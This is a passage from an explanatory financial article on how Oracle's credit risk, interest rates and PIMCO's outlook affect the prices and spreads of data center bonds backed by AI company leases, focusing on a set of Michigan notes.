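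Long bonds may be especially exposed. In a note with data from late May, PIMCO found that the gap between the spreads on the largest cloud companies' 10-year and 30-year bonds was diverging from the same gap for other nonfinancial companies. PIMCO did not think AI borrowing explained the recent rise in Treasury yields, but it expected the borrowing to put gradual pressure on them.

Comparing the notes with Broadcom's bonds gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from Oracle. If Broadcom's bonds were sold near par and are about as sensitive to interest rates as the Michigan notes, interest rates and the general retreat from AI debt together explain about 4 of the nearly 11 cents the notes have lost, and Oracle accounts for the other 7, or about 60%. Swap prices suggest a higher share. They rose by 1.23 points, about 85% of the rise in the notes' yield, though some of that also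 reflects worry about AI companies in general. Oracle's credit is probably the largest cause of the loss on either estimate.

The New Mexico notice contributed to this, but its immediate effect seems to have been small. Peck reported that spreads on data center bonds with Oracle as the tenant jumped on the morning of September 24 and had partly fallen back by the end of the day. Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 were then at 77 cents on the dollar.

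### PIMCO expects a recovery

By November, PIMCO was more optimistic about data center bonds in general. It calculated that on November 10, investment-grade bonds backed by the largest cloud companies' leases yielded about 146 basis points more than those companies' own comparable debt, down from nearly 180 in late September. Its strategist Lotfi Karoui expected the gap to narrow further as permit restrictions and higher costs delayed construction and reduced the number of new bonds, according to 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026). He expected the building program to take longer but not to become much smaller.

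Five AI companies, including Oracle, may together spend more than $1.2 trillion a year on capital projects over the next two years, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). PIMCO expects them to cut or postpone some of this spending. Many investors had instead feared that AI companies would borrow more than the market could absorb.

PIMCO benefits if investors accept its argument, because it still owns about $5 billion of the Michigan notes. But its reasoning is sound if construction slows because of permits and costs. A campus that already has its permits would then face less competition, and fewer other notes would compete with its own for investors' money. The argument fails if construction slows because customers want less computing, since Oracle would then find it harder to pay for the space it has already leased.

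A fall in the extra yield on the Michigan notes would also recover only part of the loss. If it fell by the same 34 basis points as PIMCO's average, the notes' price would rise by a little over 2 cents, to about 90. The price would almost certainly not return to 98.75 unless Oracle's own borrowing costs fell.
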